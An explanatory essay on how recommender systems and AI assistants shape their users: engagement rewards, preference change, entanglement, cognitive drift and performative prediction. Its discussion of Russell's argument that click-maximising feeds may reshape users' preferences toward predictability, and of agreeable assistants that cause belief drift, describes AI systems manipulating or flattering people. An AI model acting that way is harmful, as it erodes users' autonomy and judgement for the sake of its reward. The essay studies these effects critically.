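# How people and learning systems shape each other: feedback loops, preference change and technological entanglement

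## What does it mean for a machine to train its users?

A learning system is software that adjusts its behaviour to data, including data about how people respond to it. Video feeds, online shops, navigation apps and chat assistants all run on such software, and all of them influence the people they learn from. A video feed, for example, affects what people watch, which in turn affects the feed. A cycle like this, in which a system's output changes people's behaviour and that behaviour changes the system, is called a feedback loop. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) uses the word "coevolution" for the long process in which people and algorithms keep influencing each other. Engineers usually use "training" only for the machine's adjustment to people's data. Saying that a machine trains its users means that people also adjust to the machine, and perhaps that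 its measured performance improves as a result.

### One viewer, three evenings

Marta, an invented viewer, opens a video app because her bicycle chain keeps slipping. The app shows her nine repair guides and one downhill race. She watches one guide for four minutes and the race for forty seconds. The app records both times and slightly raises its estimate of how long she will watch racing. On the second evening, three of the ten clips are races. She watches two of them to the end, learns some of the riders' names and begins to care who wins. The app raises its estimate again. By the third evening, racing fills most of the feed. Marta watches for half an hour and scrolls past a guide to adjusting brakes that she would have opened two days earlier.

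Every evening runs through the same four steps:

1. The system acts, here by choosing which clips to show.
2. The person responds, and the encounter changes her a little.
3. The app records the response.
4. The system updates, so that the new record affects its later choices.

*Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey of the technical literature, divides the cycle into three stages: collecting data from users, fitting a model to the data, and serving the results back to users. The survey doesn't give the change in the person its own stage, although its account of serving includes an effect on people's later decisions. That change deserves its own step because no log records it. In Marta's case, the app records her watch times but not her new interest in who wins.

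That gap makes the data hard to interpret. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that once a system learns repeatedly from the same people, it becomes hard to tell whether a better score means that the system knows its users better, that the users have changed, or that they have learned from it the behaviour that earns it reward. Marta's numbers fit all three explanations. She might always have liked racing but never been shown any. *Social Physics* (2026) describes systems like this as interventions at scale, often with no untreated control group, and Marta can't be compared with a version of herself whom the app didn't influence.

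Real loops are also less closed than this one, because people hear about things from friends or go looking for them. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) allows for this in its simulation, where a recommender repeatedly scores items, shows each user the top few and retrains on what users choose, but users can also pick for themselves from the items they already know about. Pedreschi and colleagues note that there is no information on how often companies retrain their actual platforms, and that the available data typically describe people's choices without the recommendations that preceded them. Outside researchers can therefore seldom observe a full cycle of recommendation, choice and retraining.

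### The number the system increases

Marta's app contains a recommender system, a learning system that chooses which items to show a person, such as videos, posts or products. At its centre is a model, a mathematical function that takes in Marta's history and a clip and outputs a prediction. An automatic procedure called training adjusts the model's internal settings until its predictions fit the data.

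The model usually predicts engagement. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains why in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). Companies care about income and about people coming back, but an algorithm can't use either goal directly to choose what to show a given person in the next second. It can use likes, comments and minutes watched, because every post produces some. A feed is therefore roughly a list of posts ranked by predicted engagement. YouTube sorts by expected watch time. Until 2012 it used click-through rate, the share of displayed items that people click, and clickbait thumbnails spread across the site.

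Such a number is a reward: the quantity that training pushes a system to increase. The word belongs to reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error to increase reward, often summed over many steps. The system tries an action, a reward follows, and training shifts the system towards actions that brought more. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, gives the usual formulation, in which the system learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards. Written out, the sum is

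r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0, only the next click counts. With γ near 1, a click next month counts for almost as much as a click now, so a policy can score well by giving up something today. The number of future steps that count when training scores a system's behaviour is its optimisation horizon.

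Developers train chat assistants on human feedback by adjusting a model towards answers that people rate highly. Because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, developers commonly train a second model on human judgements and use it to rate answers. The reward is then approval or predicted approval, whereas for a video feed it is minutes watched.

### Why a click is not a preference

Several things about Marta can change over three evenings. Her preferences are what she wants or values, such as watching a race rather than a repair guide. Her beliefs are what she thinks is true, for instance that her old brakes are unsafe. Her habits are things she does without deciding to, like opening the app on the tram. Her recorded behaviour is whatever the app logs.

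*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) similarly distinguishes beliefs about what the world is like from preferences about what it ought to be like. But it defines a preference broadly, as any mental process, reflective or automatic, that produces liking or disliking, which includes habits. There is a case for treating habits separately, since many people have habits they would pay to get rid of.

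Economists often treat a choice as a revealed preference, assuming that a person who picks one option over another must prefer it. Platforms rely on this assumption, and choices do carry information about preferences. But people also choose for other ordinary reasons: Marta may have tapped the race because it was at the top of the screen, or because she was tired. In Russell's example, an observer who assumed perfect rationality would have to conclude that a chess player who makes a losing move wanted to lose. Better data will not fully solve this problem. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showing that an observer cannot determine both how rational someone is and what she prefers from behavior alone, without assumptions about what counts as a sensible choice. Marta's half hour of racing could equally mean that she loves racing and chooses well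 or that she would rather be asleep and chooses badly.

*Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (2024), a paper on the digital public sphere, contrasts revealed preferences with considered ones, the choices people would make with adequate information, better options and enough self-control. For example, many users deplore the heated tone of online debate but engage with heated posts anyway. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models this inconsistency mathematically. In its model, users can have long sessions that do them very little good, and a platform's changes can steadily raise engagement until users abruptly quit. Whether more engagement leaves the modeled users better or worse off depends on the direction in which the content changes.

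Platforms can instead ask people directly what they prefer, and they do some of this. But Narayanan quotes YouTube researchers explaining in 2016 that they trained on watches rather than surveys or thumbs up because they had orders of magnitude more watches. People also do not always report their preferences honestly, and the wording of a question can change their answers.

*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compares the interests that 698 users of a news recommender had declared with the categories they later clicked. For 77% of them, the most-clicked category was among their declared interests. The full lists matched poorly, with an average Jaccard overlap (the number of categories on both lists divided by the number on at least one) of 0.23. Declared interests therefore predict the main thing a person reads fairly well, but the rest poorly. Because what people read also varies with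 context, the mismatch doesn't show that the declarations are right and the clicks wrong.

Preference change, in the strict sense, is a change in what a person wants or values, rather than in what she clicks or chooses. If Marta starts clicking on race clips only because she has found out that they exist, her preferences haven't changed.

### Who changes, and who gains

Influence often runs in one direction. A television advertisement may change what a million viewers buy, but their purchases don't change the advertisement. The advertiser will study the sales figures and commission another one, but slowly, and for the audience as a whole. Librarians and friends with strong views on music have always shaped other people's choices too. According to Pedreschi and colleagues, recommenders add, among other things, a lasting record of each suggestion and the choice that followed it, and retraining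 that needs little or no human oversight.

Navigation apps and drivers change each other in a feedback loop. The app suggests a side street, drivers take it, traffic builds up there, and the new speeds alter the next suggestion. Over time, some drivers stop learning the streets. If this mutual dependence lasts, and neither the drivers' behavior nor the app's can be understood without the other, it becomes technological entanglement. But an app rewarded for accurate arrival times doesn't obviously benefit from the drivers' new habits, and the crowding may even lower its reward. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a traffic simulation in which navigation services could lengthen journeys and raise emissions once the share of drivers using them passed a threshold.

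Unlike the navigation app, a language tutor scores better because its user has changed. Osmanoglu (2023), in *New Forms of Alliances Between Humans and Technology*, describes adaptive learning tools, which alter what they teach, or how they present it, according to the learner's responses. Suppose such a tool earns reward for each correct answer in next week's exercises. A learner who has mastered the past tense gets more answers right, so the tool's score rises because she has learned, which is the purpose of a tutor.

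Marta's feed has the same structure. A viewer who has come to care about racing watches for longer, and the reward rises because she has changed. The tutor is a better case than the feed because of facts outside the loop. The learner asked for the change, she can test it by ordering dinner in Lisbon, and the reward roughly tracks what she came for. Marta came to her feed about a chain, not to become interested in racing. Even the tutor could drift toward easy exercises, since they also produce correct answers, and a learner who returns each day for easy wins has changed in a way that raises the reward.

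A change in a person can raise a system's score by accident, so a higher score does not prove that training favoured the change. Researchers say there is an influence incentive when changing the person would raise the system's reward, whether or not the system ever learns this.

### From Wiener's lift to Russell's clicks

The idea of control by feedback is much older than online feeds. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1950) set out cybernetics, a science of communication and control named after the Greek word for a steersman. He used feedback to mean that a machine acts on what it has actually done rather than what it should have done. A lift's outer door, for example, must open because the lift has arrived, not because someone sent it to that floor, or a passenger may step into an empty shaft. Wiener was willing to call the process learning when information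 about past performance changed a machine's general method as well as its next movement. His working example was Philips telephone switching equipment that gave subscribers better service on the calls they made most. He did not expect machines to dominate people unaided, but he worried that some people would use machines to control others. He saw the variety of human conduct as a safeguard because machines could not yet take it into account. Wiener later warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that machines may work so fast that people understand what they are doing only long after they have finished, when criticism no longer helps.

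Russell directly challenges that safeguard in *Human Compatible* (2019). He writes that content-selection algorithms typically aim to maximise click-through, and that a better way to do this than finding items the user already likes is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". It is easier to find items that a predictable user will click. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in their clicking, so an algorithm that learns to change its environment to gain reward will push users towards such views. He connects this to the resurgence of fascism. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he again states the mechanism without qualification but is more cautious about its effects, writing that it "may be contributing" to polarisation and extremism.

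This argument concerns what a reward favours, and it can be sound even if little of what it describes happens on actual platforms. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes but doubts that existing ones did. It argues that making a person more predictable is hard, and that any gain might be negligible compared with the simpler gain from showing her what she already likes. The post also objects that introducing someone to a new channel, so that she clicks on its later videos, is different from changing what she wants. However, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) reports a simulation in which users who act less randomly do yield more engagement, so the premise that predictability increases the reward holds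 at least there. Narayanan wrote in 2023 that people on most platforms engaged with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with little more than 5%, because "people are just not that predictable". These figures could mean that people are too erratic for any algorithm to make them regular, but they could also mean that a more regular user would be worth a great deal.

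## What is technological entanglement?

Technological entanglement is a lasting mutual dependence between a person and a technology, in which the behavior of each can't be explained without the other. By the third evening, Marta watches half an hour of downhill racing partly because her feed shows it to her, and the feed is full of races partly because she watches them. If this continues, the two are entangled. The phrase has no founding text. Several fields use the word "entanglement" in different senses, some broad enough to cover any object a person has ever handled.

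The computer scientist Danny Hillis gave a popular version of the idea in his 2016 essay *The Enlightenment Is Dead, Long Live the Entanglement*. He argues that people have built machines and institutions too complex for their makers to understand, and now have to bargain with them. NPR Illinois (2016) credits Hillis with the phrase "the Entanglement" and uses it for an era of technologies too complex for anyone to grasp. But complexity isn't the same as mutual dependence. A power grid can be too complex for its own engineers to understand without learning anything about the people who use it. Hillis does call people and their technology codependent, but his examples include contact lenses, Wikipedia and the atmosphere, and it is hard to say what they have in common.

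### Four accounts of people and things

The archaeologist Ian Hodder argues that things enable people to do more, but that relying on them then limits what else people can do. For example, a plastered wall shelters a family, but the family has to keep replastering it. Island Lives, an archaeology project that uses the idea, calls these two sides positive and negative dependence, and adds that negative dependence becomes harder to escape over time. The project traces the idea to the anthropologist Nicholas Thomas, who studied how gifts and trade goods shaped relations between Pacific Islanders and Westerners, and credits Hodder with turning it into a general theory.

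In *Entangled*, Hodder (2023) distinguishes weaker entanglements from stronger ones. The revised edition also adds a chapter on how people become entangled with one another, because Hodder had come to criticise the widespread view that humans and things are symmetrical partners. His criticism applies well to learning systems, since the employees who chose the reward for Marta's feed can change it and she can't.

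Karen Barad, a physicist and philosopher, makes a much stronger claim: separate things take shape only within their relation. Barad calls this "intra-action", replacing "interaction", which suggests that two things exist separately and then meet. The idea is part of a theory called agential realism, which Barad set out in *Posthumanist Performativity* (2003). Speed and Disley, in *Intra-actions data driven systems*, summarise it as the view that relations come before the things they relate, and trace it to the physicist Niels Bohr, for whom objects have no inherently definite boundaries. In the interview *Intra-actions*, Barad adds that individuals do exist, but are "not individually determinate" outside particular relations.

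Barad's full account is hard to combine with the study of feedback loops because it challenges the ordinary idea that a cause comes first and produces an effect. The four steps of Marta's evening depend on that idea, since the app shows a clip and then she responds. A weaker reading is easier to use. Marta existed before she opened the app, but she became a racing fan as her feed came to be made mostly of races, and the two changes happened together.

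The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek focuses on how technology shapes experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* places him in postphenomenology, whose main representative, Don Ihde, treats technology as a mediator between people and the world. Verbeek refined this idea and gave it a moral dimension. A FutureLearn course text on mediation theory gives two examples: mobile phones help shape how people experience each other, and systems that adjust a car's speed help shape how people drive. On this view, the feed that delivers clips to Marta also affects what she considers worth an evening. However, mediation doesn't require the technology to change in return, since a phone can alter a friendship without learning anything about either friend.

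Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology who worked at the research laboratory Xerox PARC, is usually cited on the question of where agency is located. Kropp and Renner's *Automation, Co-Agency and Responsibility* cites her 2007 work among accounts of how technology, social setting, agency and responsibility intertwine in practice. Uzwyshyn, on a personal website about AI research, describes her concept of "situated action" as intelligence that arises between agents and their surroundings, outside any single mind. When a driver follows a navigation app into a side street, asking only whether the driver or the app chose it leaves out most of what happened, including the traffic jam that made the street look attractive and the driver's habit of not checking the route.

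### Entanglement enters the study of computers

Human-computer interaction, or HCI, is the academic field that studies how people use computers and how to design for them. Its name contains the assumption that Barad rejects. Frauenberger (2019), in *Entanglement HCI The Next Wave?*, argues that people are now so closely tied to technologies such as virtual reality, artificial intelligence and neural implants that the field's foundations need to change. He reviews four theories, which are Barad's agential realism, the postphenomenology that Verbeek works in, actor-network theory and object-oriented ontology. *Entanglement theories*, an unsigned set of notes, briefly explains the last two. In actor-network theory, anything that alters a course of action counts as an actor, whether a person or a door. Object-oriented ontology holds that every object has a reality independent of human perception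 or use.

Frauenberger then asks for changes in four areas:

- **The relation.** Researchers should study what people and technologies do together, and stop treating the two as finished parties that meet at a screen.
- **Knowledge.** They should build their findings around phenomena, meaning whole situations of use.
- **Ethics.** They should trace accountability through the relation, a task that Fuchsberger and Frauenberger (2023), in *Doing responsibilities in entangled worlds*, later took up.
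- **Design.** Designers should move beyond user-centred design, the practice of starting from what users need.

Marta would have talked about bicycle chains if a designer had interviewed her before the first evening, and about racing a month later. Both interviews would be accurate, but the product would have helped cause the difference, so "find out what users need" is incomplete advice. *Eff the ineffable* (2022), a paper on HCI methods, reports that Frauenberger instead calls for speculative enactments, in which people act out life with technology that may not exist yet, and agonistic design, which brings conflicts into the open. The aim is to design for meaningful relations with technology.

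Other researchers have adopted some of his ideas. According to *The Centers and Margins of Modeling Humans in Well-being Technologies* (2025), interest in agential realism is growing in HCI, where some now use it to rethink measurement and data. One possible reason is that measuring something can change it. For example, a person who worries about last night's sleep-tracker score may sleep badly tonight, and the tracker will then record that bad night. But the field hasn't settled on a theory. In *Entangling entanglement*, a study of digital musical instruments, Morrison and McPherson (2024) observe that researchers don't yet agree on which sources support "Entanglement HCI" or how those sources should guide design. At this stage it is a research programme that suggests what to study but makes few predictions that could turn out wrong.

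### Drift

*Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, February 2026) presents a framework that comes closer to making predictions. It defines entanglement as a "sustained, reciprocal coupling" in which a person's thinking and an adaptive artificial system influence each other over repeated interactions. This definition is psychological and includes no claim about what exists before what.

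The argument starts from three premises. People's existing beliefs affect what they ask. People hand mental effort over to AI systems and tend to trust the answers. The systems fit their answers to the user, drawing on memory, inferred preferences and a tendency to agree. Together, these make each conversation smoother than the last. For example, a runner with a sore knee might suspect his shoes. He asks an assistant which shoes are bad for knees, then which are better, then which to buy. The assistant remembers the shoes and keeps returning to them. After a month he is certain that the shoes are to blame, although he has learned nothing new about his knee and has never asked what else could be wrong with it.

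Lopez-Lopez and colleagues call such a change drift, meaning a gradual, often unnoticed move away from a baseline towards a state the person would not typically have reached alone. Cognitive drift affects beliefs, confidence and the standard of evidence a person expects. Behavioural drift affects what people do, such as how much they delegate, how often they check an answer, and how they act after the conversation. Drift could also reach people who never use an assistant. For example, if one family member becomes very sure of AI-supported political claims, the rest of the household may also come to expect less checking.

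Drift need not be harmful, since learning also changes people gradually. Even accurate answers can narrow a person's questions if they are fluent and agreeable enough, so correcting the assistant's errors would not solve the problem. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues propose improving metacognition, a person's monitoring and control of their own thinking, by teaching simple routines for four moments. Before starting, the user decides whether the assistant is serving as a tool, an adviser or something else. When an answer feels unusually convincing, the user asks for the strongest counterargument. Every week or so, the user looks for questions they keep asking in new words. Before acting on an answer, the user checks it independently, with a compulsory delay if the stakes are high.

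If drift lowers the standard at which people feel a need to check, the people who most need these routines will feel the least need for them. Routines fixed in advance partly avoid this problem, since a weekly review doesn't depend on feeling doubtful. The framework also suggests standing instructions for the assistant to play devil's advocate, but their effect depends on how well the assistant follows them.

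Much of this is conjecture. The paper uses that word for its central claim, that entanglement, drift and metacognition together characterise thinking in sustained use of AI, and for its suggestion that the framework applies well beyond chatbots. It reports no new experiment. Earlier studies, including work on measured changes in users' judgement, support some of the premises, but they don't establish the whole chain from smoother conversations to months of drift to lower standards of evidence across a population. The proposed remedies also haven't been tested in this setting. The paper's example of a lawyer who cites non-existent cases in court is weak evidence of drift, because he could have made that mistake the first time he used a chatbot. A delusional conversation that lasts for weeks looks more like drift, but the definition requires a comparison with what the person would have come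 to believe alone, and one case can't provide that.

### A working definition

These sources can be combined into a definition that is narrow enough to use. A person and a system are technologically entangled when their relationship passes three tests:

1. **Adaptation:** each side adapts to the other, and the changes last.
2. **Explanation:** nobody can adequately explain either side's conduct while leaving the other out.
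3. **Cost of leaving:** the person would lose something substantial by stopping.

This definition combines ideas from the works above but does not appear in this form in any of them. The adaptation test comes from Lopez-Lopez and colleagues. The explanation test keeps the usable part of Barad's work and of Suchman's question about agency. The difficulty of leaving is Hodder's negative dependence. Verbeek's concept of mediation helps identify what has changed in the person, which may be how things look to her as much as what she does.

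The explanation test concerns what Marta would have done if the feed had shown her something else. A model could predict her next evening very well from her past viewing alone, but that wouldn't show that the feed is irrelevant, because her past viewing already reflects its influence. A cancellation fee makes leaving harder but creates no entanglement. Under the cost test, the difficulty has to come from the adaptation, for instance because the person has let a skill lapse or because a rival service doesn't have their history.

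| | Does each side adapt? | Does explaining each side require the other? | Is leaving costly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | Only the carpenter does | No | Yes, for a carpenter |
| Thermostat | No, it follows a setting | No | Slightly |
| Fixed route planner | Only the driver does | No, the same request always gives the same route | Yes, if the driver no longer knows the streets |
| Personalised feed | Yes | Usually, to a degree that varies | Somewhat, and more with long use |
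| Chat assistant with memory | Yes | Probably, after months of reliance | Potentially very |

A person can depend on a tool without being entangled with it. Carpenters depend completely on hammers, and their hands and skills change with use, but a hammer doesn't change its behaviour according to who is holding it. An ordinary thermostat uses feedback in Wiener's sense, but it only compares the temperature with a setting. A thermostat that learned a household's routine would begin to meet the adaptation test, but the household could still replace it in an afternoon.

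A fixed route planner, with a stored map and no traffic data, creates one-way dependence because it doesn't adapt to drivers. A navigation app that learns from traffic adapts to drivers in general, but hardly at all to any one of them. A city's drivers may therefore be entangled with the app as a group, even though each driver only depends on it.

Marta's feed passes the adaptation test if her new interest in racing lasts. Three evenings are too few to tell, and she would lose little by deleting the app tomorrow. After three years, she would give up a finely adjusted feed and whatever place it had taken in her day. For the chat assistant, the result depends more on its design. Without memory, it adapts to a user within a conversation and then starts afresh, so most of the lasting change is in the user. An assistant with memory also keeps a record of the user between conversations. Someone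 who has used it for a year to draft letters and plan work would lose that record by leaving, and might also find it harder than before to write a difficult letter unaided.

### Is the word too vague, and is any of this new?

Some uses of "entanglement" deserve the criticism that it is a metaphor nobody can test. Geronazzo and Serafin (2022), in *Sonic Interactions in Virtual Environments*, describe an "auditory digital twin", a counterpart of the listener through which a virtual-reality system filters sound for that person. They write that in an immersive environment the listener and the twin "cannot exist" without each other. Read literally, this is false, because the listener still exists after taking off the headset. If it means only that anyone hearing the simulation hears it through the twin, it is true by definition and no observation could count against it.

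The word can also describe an ideal rather than a mechanism. In *Entangled AI*, Köves, Feher and colleagues (2024) asked 16 people in Hungary, most of whom worked in or around AI, to imagine an ideal future and work out the steps towards it, with goals set for 2060. The participants pictured AI as closely interconnected with people, society and nature. They didn't use the word "entangled", which the researchers borrowed from quantum physics afterwards. In the researchers' usage, entanglement assumes that AI should serve nature, well-being and justice together. A feed that made its users miserable would fall short of this ideal but could still pass all three tests above. The researchers also value the quantum image of a change in one element instantly affecting the others, whereas Marta's influence on her feed takes time because it has to pass through a log and an update.

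The three tests answer the sceptic because a product can fail them, and an experiment could show whether it does. Researchers might give one group of volunteers a feed that keeps adapting to them, a second group a feed that stops learning after the first day, and a third group a feed that adapts to someone else's clicks. If all three groups have the same interests and habits six months later, the mutual adaptation made no difference to them and the claim of entanglement fails. Taking the feed away for a fortnight would give some indication of how much people lose by leaving it. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues call for similar studies, which would follow people over repeated interactions and treat the person and the AI system as a single unit of analysis. The definition would still be somewhat vague, because it doesn't specify how long "lasting" is or how much loss is enough. Hodder distinguishes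 weaker and stronger entanglements, which suggests treating both as matters of degree.

The other objection is correct that all tools have always shaped their users, and Verbeek's theory depends on this. A University of Cambridge article about the researcher Watson similarly presents AI as perhaps the most visible example of a "deepening entanglement with technological systems" that includes smartphones. Even hammers change over time, because toolmakers watch carpenters and revise their designs. But toolmakers, like the television advertiser, adapt slowly and for everyone at once, whereas Marta's feed changed overnight for her alone.

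Entanglement isn't unique to software. A shepherd and a sheepdog adapt to each other for years, until the habits of each make little sense without the other and either would struggle to work with a replacement. But the shepherd decides what the dog is trained to do, whereas Marta has no say in what her feed is rewarded for.

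## What happens when a system keeps learning from behaviour it has shaped?

A feed can change its viewers even if changing them doesn't increase its reward. Suppose an app only has to predict how much racing people will watch. It fills their feeds according to its predictions, and every month its engineers refit it to the latest viewing records. This procedure doesn't favour viewers who watch a lot of racing over those who watch little, because the app is scored only on accuracy. People's viewing can still end up very different from what it would have been without the app.

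This is an example of performative prediction, which is prediction that changes the outcome it predicts. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) begins with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because people would act on any authoritative forecast and so change the economy it described. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a forecast can allow for its own effect. On a square graph with the prediction on the horizontal axis and the resulting outcome on the vertical axis, an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right must meet the diagonal, where prediction and outcome are equal. A forecast at that point still comes true after it is published.

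The argument fails if the line jumps. Suppose all drivers take a road when an app predicts it will be less than half full, and all avoid it otherwise. The road then fills up after any forecast below half full and empties after any other forecast, so no single forecast comes true.

Even where a self-consistent forecast exists, someone has to find it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in an earlier paper also titled *Performative Prediction*, asked whether engineers find it by retraining, as they already do when their data shift. They let the data depend on the model in use, whereas standard theory assumes that the data come from a fixed source. They write D(θ) for the data that appear when a model with settings θ is in use. Retraining then means choosing the settings with the lowest error on the data that the previous model produced. A model is *stable* if retraining returns the same model.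 It is *optimal* if no other model would have a lower error when each is judged on the data it would itself produce.

### Retraining by hand

Let p be the app's prediction of how many hours of racing the average viewer will watch in a week. Viewers who get no racing in their feeds look for it themselves and watch 1 hour. Each predicted hour puts more racing in the feed and adds half an hour of viewing, so that

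average viewing = 1 + 0.5p

The first model predicts 0 hours, and viewers watch 1 hour. The engineers retrain, the new model predicts 1, and viewers watch 1.5 hours. The next model predicts 1.5, and viewers watch 1.75. The gap to 2 halves every time. Retraining would no longer change the prediction at 2, because a prediction of 2 hours produces 2 hours of viewing.

The outcome depends on how strongly people respond. The table gives the prediction after each round for three different responses, always starting from 0.

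| Round | 1 + 0.5p | 1 + 1.5p | 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 4.75 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 8.125 | 0 |
| Long run | settles at 2 | grows without limit | alternates forever |

With a coefficient of 1.5, each round produces a larger change than the one before. Real viewers have limited time, so their viewing would eventually have to level off, but until then every retraining makes the model's last prediction look too low. The third column resembles the case of the road that fills when the app calls it empty. In general, each round multiplies the remaining distance by the coefficient, so retraining settles if the coefficient lies between −1 and 1.

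Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this rule for models with many settings. Three quantities matter. The sensitivity ε measures how far the data move when the model's settings move by one unit. The number γ measures how sharply the error rises on either side of its lowest point, and β measures how much a change in the data can tilt the error curve. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

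ε < γ/β

For squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition becomes ε < 1, as in the table. When it holds, each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so retraining needs only a few rounds when the response is weak. If any one of the conditions fails, Perdomo and colleagues can construct a case in which retraining never settles.

### Why accuracy cannot reveal influence

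The settled model predicts 2 hours of viewing, and viewers watch 2 hours on average. Without the model, they would watch 1 hour. An auditor who compared predictions with outcomes would find nothing wrong, even though the model causes half of the viewing.

More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because once the process has settled, the records contain only one value of p. They fit the true rule, 1 + 0.5p, no better than they fit 2 + 0p, under which the app has no influence, or 0.2 + 0.9p, under which it accounts for nearly everything. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data the engineers get back never contradicts the model.

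*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that an algorithm can efficiently find calibrated predictions however those predictions affect outcomes, as long as the outcomes stay within fixed limits. If predictions are calibrated, about 70% of the people given a 70% chance of doing something do it, and this match can hold within many subgroups at once. The method works even for the road that jumps between full and empty, because the model can pick at random between forecasts just below and just above half, which makes them right on average. To someone who sees only the resulting data, such a model can look like an excellent forecaster that influences no one.

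Medicine has examples with higher stakes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, contrasts two hospital models. The first estimates a patient's risk of dying. A high estimate can lead doctors to replace life-saving treatment with supportive care, and when the patient dies, the prediction is counted as correct. The second estimates a discharged patient's risk of early readmission. A high estimate triggers follow-up care, and when the patient stays well as a result, the prediction is counted as wrong. Accuracy therefore overstates the first model's value and understates the second's.

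A different prediction would reveal the influence. If the engineers gave a random group of viewers a feed with no racing, those viewers would watch 1 hour and the gap would be plain. Old logs from the first rounds could also help, provided that nothing else changed in those months. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) separates the effect of retraining a model from the effect of deploying one at all. At a stable point, retraining has roughly no effect, but in the racing example the effect of deployment is still a full hour a week. The paper also notes that the framework of Perdomo and colleagues can't express the effect of deployment, because it always assumes that some model is in use.

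### Two ways to be right

A stable model need not be the best one, even by its own measure of error. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, but the same example works for a feed with two kinds of viewer. When the forecast is 50% for everyone, cyclists click on a race 70% of the time and other viewers 30%. Raising the forecast for cyclists makes them click a little more, and lowering it for the others makes them click a little less. If each ten-point rise in the forecast for cyclists adds two points to their click rate, retraining settles on a forecast of 75%, and they click 75% of the time.

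A model that forecast 83% would be wrong, since viewers would click only about 77% of the time. But its average squared error would be 0.183, lower than the 0.188 for an accurate forecast of 75%, because the exaggerated forecast would raise the click rate and make viewers slightly easier to predict.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two routes to a low error: learning, which fits the model to people as they are, and steering, which moves people to where the model's error is smaller. Plain retraining doesn't search for the 83% model, because it only picks the settings that would have done best on the last batch of data. It changes viewers as a by-product. If a system is rewarded for changing users, however, its training can favour the change itself.

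The difference between stable and optimal models is small when people respond weakly to predictions, and Perdomo and colleagues prove an upper bound on it that shrinks as the response weakens. In other cases, the difference can be as large as possible. Suppose that any forecast of how likely people are to click fulfils itself exactly. A forecast of 50% for everyone is then perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish those who will click from those who won't. A forecast of 100% would also come true and would have no error. Perdomo proves that, in general, calibrated predictions can explain none of the variation in outcomes. Accuracy is therefore too weak a goal for a model that affects what it predicts. Someone also has to decide which of the self-consistent outcomes is worth having, which can't be determined from the data.

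### Where the loop closes

The mathematics above assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whenever engineers deploy it, so it can't account for a viewer who remains a racing fan after the feed has moved on to other topics. It also treats every change in the data alike. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) divides the process into parts and identifies five places where a system's decision can feed back into it.

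| Loop | What the recommendation changes | In Marta's feed |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the system | Viewers bored by racing leave, and the app learns from those who stay |
| Individual | The person | Marta starts to care who wins |
| Feature | The person's record | Her history fills with races because the app showed her races |
| Model | Which cases reach the training data | The app never finds out whether she would have liked the clips it held back |
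| Outcome | The response itself | She taps a race because it is at the top |

The individual and outcome loops matter most for preference change. Both produce more clicks on races, but only the individual loop changes what Marta wants. Pagan and colleagues show the difference by simulating a platform with 1,000 users and one item to recommend. When recommendations changed people's interests, users who started out fairly interested became very interested and the rest lost interest. When recommendations changed only the chance of a click, interests did not change, but the retrained model's estimates of them became wrong by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A user in the second case keeps getting recommendations for things she has clicked on but doesn't care about.

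Feedback loops aren't always harmful. In another version of the simulation, the platform initially underestimated one group's interest, and the feature loop removed the error as new clicks came in. The sampling loop did more damage, as users who got no recommendation left and newcomers tended to resemble the users already there. One group shrank from 504 users to 89.

Pagan and colleagues also advise against sorting loops into positive and negative. Engineers call a loop negative when it dampens changes, but other writers use the word for a loop with bad results. Asking whether and where a loop settles is more informative. The loop in the racing example amplifies every change but still settles at 2.

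### From one viewer to a whole market

Outcomes for a group can differ from what its individual members experience. Pedreschi and colleagues describe how, in 2017, navigation apps sent drivers off congested highways and through Leonia, a small town in New Jersey. The route made sense for each driver, but residents couldn't get out of their driveways. The researchers propose a field called human-AI coevolution to study such cases. It would combine AI with complexity science, which studies how large patterns arise from many interacting parts, and would measure effects on individuals, recommended items, models and the system as a whole.

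Researchers could track an outcome, such as the variety of products that people buy, from one retraining to the next if they had records of full cycles, which outsiders seldom get. In the racing example, they would see the rise from 1 hour to 2 only if they began measuring early, because every round looks the same once the loop settles. Pedreschi and colleagues also suggest that platforms give outsiders a way to run controlled experiments, which would avoid this problem.

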